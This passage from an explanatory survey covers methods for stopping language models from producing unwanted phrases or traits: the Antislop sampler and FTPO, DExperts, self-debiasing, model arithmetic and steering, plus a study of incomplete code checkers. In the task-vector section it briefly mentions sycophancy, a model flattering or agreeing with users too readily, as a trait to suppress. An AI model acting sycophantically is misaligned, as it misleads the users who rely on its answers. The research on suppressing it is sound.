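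The sampler was also tested with prompts for stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. At a ban strength of 0.4, it removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed the phrases when they were requested.

The same procedure works for sentence patterns. The model Qwen3-4B overused sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", and the sampler removed all of them.

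### Thousands of patterns

The main comparison used Gemma-3-12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. For each setting, the researchers generated 1,000 texts, and GPT-5 scored their quality from 0 to 100. The original model scored 67.8.

The sampler removed all the banned patterns, and its texts scored higher than the original model's. Token banning made the writing repetitive, misspelt and incoherent, and the quality score fell to 28 with 8,000 banned patterns. Paech and colleagues consider token banning unusable even with 2,000 patterns.

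The sampler is slow because it may go back hundreds of times in one text. It generated 69% fewer tokens per second with 1,000 patterns and 96% fewer with 8,000. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases because few users need such long lists and the implementation could be faster.

To avoid the delay, they also trained the prohibitions into the model. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the preferred ones "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), raises the preferred logits until they exceed the rejected one by a set margin, and penalises changes to the other logits.

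The table compares FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer one response to another. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, on a scale where the original model scores 100. The paper also plots diversity for the sampler and token banning, but gives exact figures only for the trained models.

| Method and list length | Banned patterns removed | Quality | Diversity |
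|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

Lengthening the list mainly made models trained with FTPO worse at avoiding the patterns on it. Models trained with DPO avoided them about as well as before, but the quality and diversity of their writing fell sharply. FTPO was also weaker on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, where it removed only 66% of 1,000 patterns. The researchers had trained only this model's output layer because it easily became repetitive.

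When Paech and colleagues switched off the margin that stops FTPO from pushing further, the model avoided 98% of the banned patterns, up from 85% with the usual settings. But quality fell to 19.6 because the model repeated single words.

### A local rewrite

None of these tests compares the relative frequencies of allowed texts, but the two-letter example from the previous section shows how the sampler can differ from the target distribution. AA is forbidden and all four strings start out equally likely, so each allowed string should have a probability of one third. The Antislop sampler at full strength replaces the first letter with B whenever it has written AA, which gives AB a probability of 25% and BA and BB 37.5% each. Local masking gives AB 50%, an error twice as large in the opposite direction.

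If the model writes B after A only once in 10,000 times, the sampler produces AB with a probability of 0.005%, close to the target's 0.01%. Returning to the start of the phrase therefore avoids masking's worst failure.

Larger errors can come from the text before the phrase, because the sampler never revises that text. Suppose half of a model's stories have an opening that leads to a banned phrase 99% of the time, and the other half never lead to one. In the target distribution, only about 1% of stories would have that opening. The sampler would still use it half the time and change the later wording to avoid the phrase.

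This departure from the target distribution is useful for creative writing. Someone who bans "voice barely above a whisper" probably wants the same scene in fresher words, whereas the target distribution would make whispering scenes rarer.

FTPO also departs from the target by changing the relative probabilities of the tokens that weren't rejected. Lowering only the rejected token's logit would keep those probabilities in proportion. But in one experiment with the usual settings, the preferred tokens' logits rose by 1.23 on average and the unrelated tokens' logits fell by 0.26. A change of that size makes the preferred tokens about 4.4 times as likely relative to the unrelated ones.

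### Subtracting the logits of an unwanted model

Banning a list of phrases can't exclude a trait such as toxicity. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) shows that a model can write biased text using only words that are harmless in themselves. The paper also tests a list of 403 banned words, which reduced unwanted text but blocked harmless uses of those words.

Another approach is to use a second model that imitates the unwanted text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained an "anti-expert" on toxic online comments and an "expert" on non-toxic ones. At each step, the sampler combines their logits with those of the main model:

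z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the main model's logit for a token, z⁺ is the expert's, z⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength. Without a separate expert, the main model takes its place, and the formula becomes

(1 + α) · z − α · z⁻

In terms of probabilities, the sampler multiplies p(v), the main model's probability for token v, by (p(v)/p⁻(v))^α and rescales. This is the token version of negative guidance, and it extends to k unwanted traits in the same way:

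p(v) · (p(v)/p₁(v))^α ⋯ (p(v)/pₖ(v))^α

Liu and colleagues mention that their formula can include several anti-experts, but they tested only one. They applied the formula to GPT-2 with α = 2 and generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. They used a larger version of GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. High perplexity suggests less fluent writing.

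| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Subtracting the anti-expert alone doubled the perplexity and made the continuations less varied. The anti-expert had learned the style of online comments as well as their toxicity, so subtracting its logits steers the text away from both. Adding an expert trained on the same kind of comments cancels much of the shared style. Avoiding a long list of traits might therefore require a matching expert for each anti-expert.

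Subtraction can also promote absurd tokens. If the main model gives a token a probability of one in 10,000 and the anti-expert gives it one in 100 million, the formula with α = 2 multiplies the token's weight by 100 million. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues consider only the main model's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes contrastive decoding, which uses the same subtraction but keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. Such filters reduce the problem, but they also remove unlikely tokens that the user never prohibited.

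### Two traits that overlap

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Your plan is" for a user who wants to avoid insults and rudeness. Only "idiotic" breaks these prohibitions. One anti-expert imitates insults, the other imitates rude language, and α is 1.

| Next word | Original model | Insult model | Rude model | Subtract insults | Subtract both | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant | 40% | 10% | 20% | 76.9% | 87.9% | 50% |
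| strange | 40% | 40% | 40% | 19.2% | 11.0% | 50% |
| idiotic | 20% | 50% | 40% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0% |

Subtracting both models makes "idiotic" rare, but it also makes "pleasant" eight times as likely as "strange", although both words are allowed and were equally likely before. This happens because both anti-experts make "pleasant" less likely than the original model does, and the formula raises its score once for each of them. Neither anti-expert makes "strange" more likely than the original model does.

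The method of Schick and colleagues avoids this double counting. For each trait, they put a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" before the prompt and compare the model's new probability for each token with the original. The sampler penalizes a token only if some trait raises its probability, and only for the trait that raises it most. If that increase is Δ, the sampler multiplies the token's probability by exp(−λΔ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

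In the example, the largest increase for "idiotic" is 0.3, from 20% to 50%. With λ = 10, its probability falls to 1.2%, and "pleasant" and "strange" get 49.4% each. Subtracting both models reduces "idiotic" to about the same probability. Listing the same trait again under another name would not change these probabilities.

Schick and colleagues used this rule on GPT-2 to suppress six overlapping traits at once, including toxicity, severe toxicity and profanity. They tested it on 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The rates below are averages over the six traits, as judged by an automatic classifier. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text and indicates how well the edited model still predicts ordinary writing.

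| Setting | Texts with an unwanted trait | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

Mild suppression hardly affected the model's predictions of ordinary text, while strong suppression raised perplexity by 22%. Human raters found about half as many unwanted traits at the strongest setting and judged the texts slightly more fluent. The researchers didn't suppress the traits one at a time, so the harm from each extra prohibition is unknown.

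### Leaving other tokens alone

In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) combine models using weighted sums of their log probabilities, with negative weights for unwanted traits. They note that plain subtraction shifts the whole distribution even if only a few tokens are toxic. With their union operator, they instead subtract the larger of the main model's and the toxic model's log probabilities for each token.

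After rescaling, the tokens that the toxic model doesn't favour keep their original proportions. For a token that it does favour, the probability becomes proportional to

p(v) · (p(v)/p_toxic(v))^(λ/(1−λ))

With their setting of λ = 0.96, the exponent is 24. A token the toxic model makes 10% more likely becomes about ten times rarer, and one it makes twice as likely becomes about 17 million times rarer. The operator therefore nearly bans every token the toxic model prefers, including harmless ones.

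In one test, language models replied to 2,000 toxic messages from the internet forum 4chan. With Pythia-12B, plain subtraction lowered the toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4. The union operator lowered toxicity to 0.170 without raising perplexity. With Llama-2-13B, neither method raised perplexity. These tests subtracted only one trait.

Overlap also matters when the traits are wanted. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-2-7B continue film reviews under two combined instructions, one for non-toxic text with a slightly negative tone and the other for very positive text. The ordinary weighted sum gave an average positivity score of 0.533, and a rule designed to account for the overlap gave 0.556. When the instructions pushed the tone in the same direction, the weighted sum's score rose by less than 1%. Both the conflict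 and the double counting had small effects in this test.

### Several unwanted traits inside the model

More recent work suppresses several traits by changing the model's weights or internal signals instead of its logits. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) calculates separate weight edits against malice, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), then adds them together. The combinations mostly suppressed the traits as well as the separate edits did, or better. Applying all three edits to Llama 3.1 suppressed sycophancy by 12.68 points more than the best single edit, but lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test. Sycophancy may have fallen further because the edits against malice and hallucination also reduce it.

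When several steering vectors are simply added to a model's internal signals, they often interfere with each other and the output gets worse, according to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026). A theorem in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) implies that removing one trait while keeping another is easiest when the traits are unrelated or opposed, and becomes harder as they align. For example, removing arrogance while keeping confidence could be difficult if the model represents them in similar ways.

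### When a checker rejects valid programs

The extra exclusions can come from the rule itself as well as from the sampler, if the software that checks the rule rejects valid outputs. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied this in TypeScript, a programming language that checks whether a program uses each kind of data correctly.

They used a checker by Niels Mündler and colleagues that reads an unfinished program and blocks a token if it finds no valid way to finish the program after that token. The checker is incomplete because it rejects some legal features, such as calls to functions that the program defines further down.

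Six language models attempted 159 programming tasks from HumanEval, a standard collection, and two of them also attempted 390 tasks from another, MBPP. Each model tried each task ten times at each of three temperatures, both with and without the checker, which produced about 104,000 programs in total. (A higher temperature makes sampling more random.) The next table gives some results for HumanEval at the lowest temperature. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests.

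| Model | Correct, no checker | Correct, checker | Valid, no checker | Valid, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

The checker lowered the share of correct programs in all 24 combinations of model, task collection and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. In three of the four rows above, it also reduced the share of valid programs, which it was supposed to increase. One reason is that programs often reached the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds before they were finished. With Gemma-2-2B, 6.4% of programs did so with the checker and 0.1% without it.

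The checker rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 valid programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without it.

In one rejected program, the model called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it. If the checker runs during generation, it blocks that name after the model has written "is". The model then writes `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The finished program is valid but gives the wrong answer. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

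At the lowest temperature, programs written with the checker were significantly less probable under the original model on 22% of tasks on average, and more probable on about 2%. When both methods solved a task, their programs were about equally probable.

Some of this loss probably comes from local masking. An exact sampler for the same faulty rule would still exclude the 982 valid programs, but it would account for the rule earlier, for example by defining `isPalindrome` before calling it. The study doesn't include such a sampler, so its results don't show how much of the loss comes from masking and how much from the faulty rule.

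Biagiola and colleagues also trained two of the models to write programs that the checker accepts. With the checker on, Qwen-2.5-32B's share of correct HumanEval programs rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the checker. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap nearly closed, but mainly because its score without the checker fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. So training a model to fit an incomplete rule can reduce the conflict between them by making the model worse.

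### One forbidden space

A second experiment used TOML, a simple configuration file format for which the researchers could write a complete grammar. They then removed one feature at a time. The models had to produce each of 100 documents ten times, and the table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference solution.

| Rule | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
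| No rule | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys, a type of shorthand | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made many syntax errors without it. Forbidding comments or dotted keys did no harm. But forbidding the space before an equals sign cut the largest model's success rate by 97%, even though that space doesn't affect a document's meaning. The model ran out of time on 86.5% of its attempts.

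For two of the three models, this rule did more damage than forbidding all optional spaces, even though it allows every document that the stricter rule allows, including ones with `name=1`. Correct documents were still available, but the models produced them less often. The number of outputs that a rule excludes doesn't predict the damage, because even a small exclusion can do severe damage if it blocks a token that the model almost always uses.
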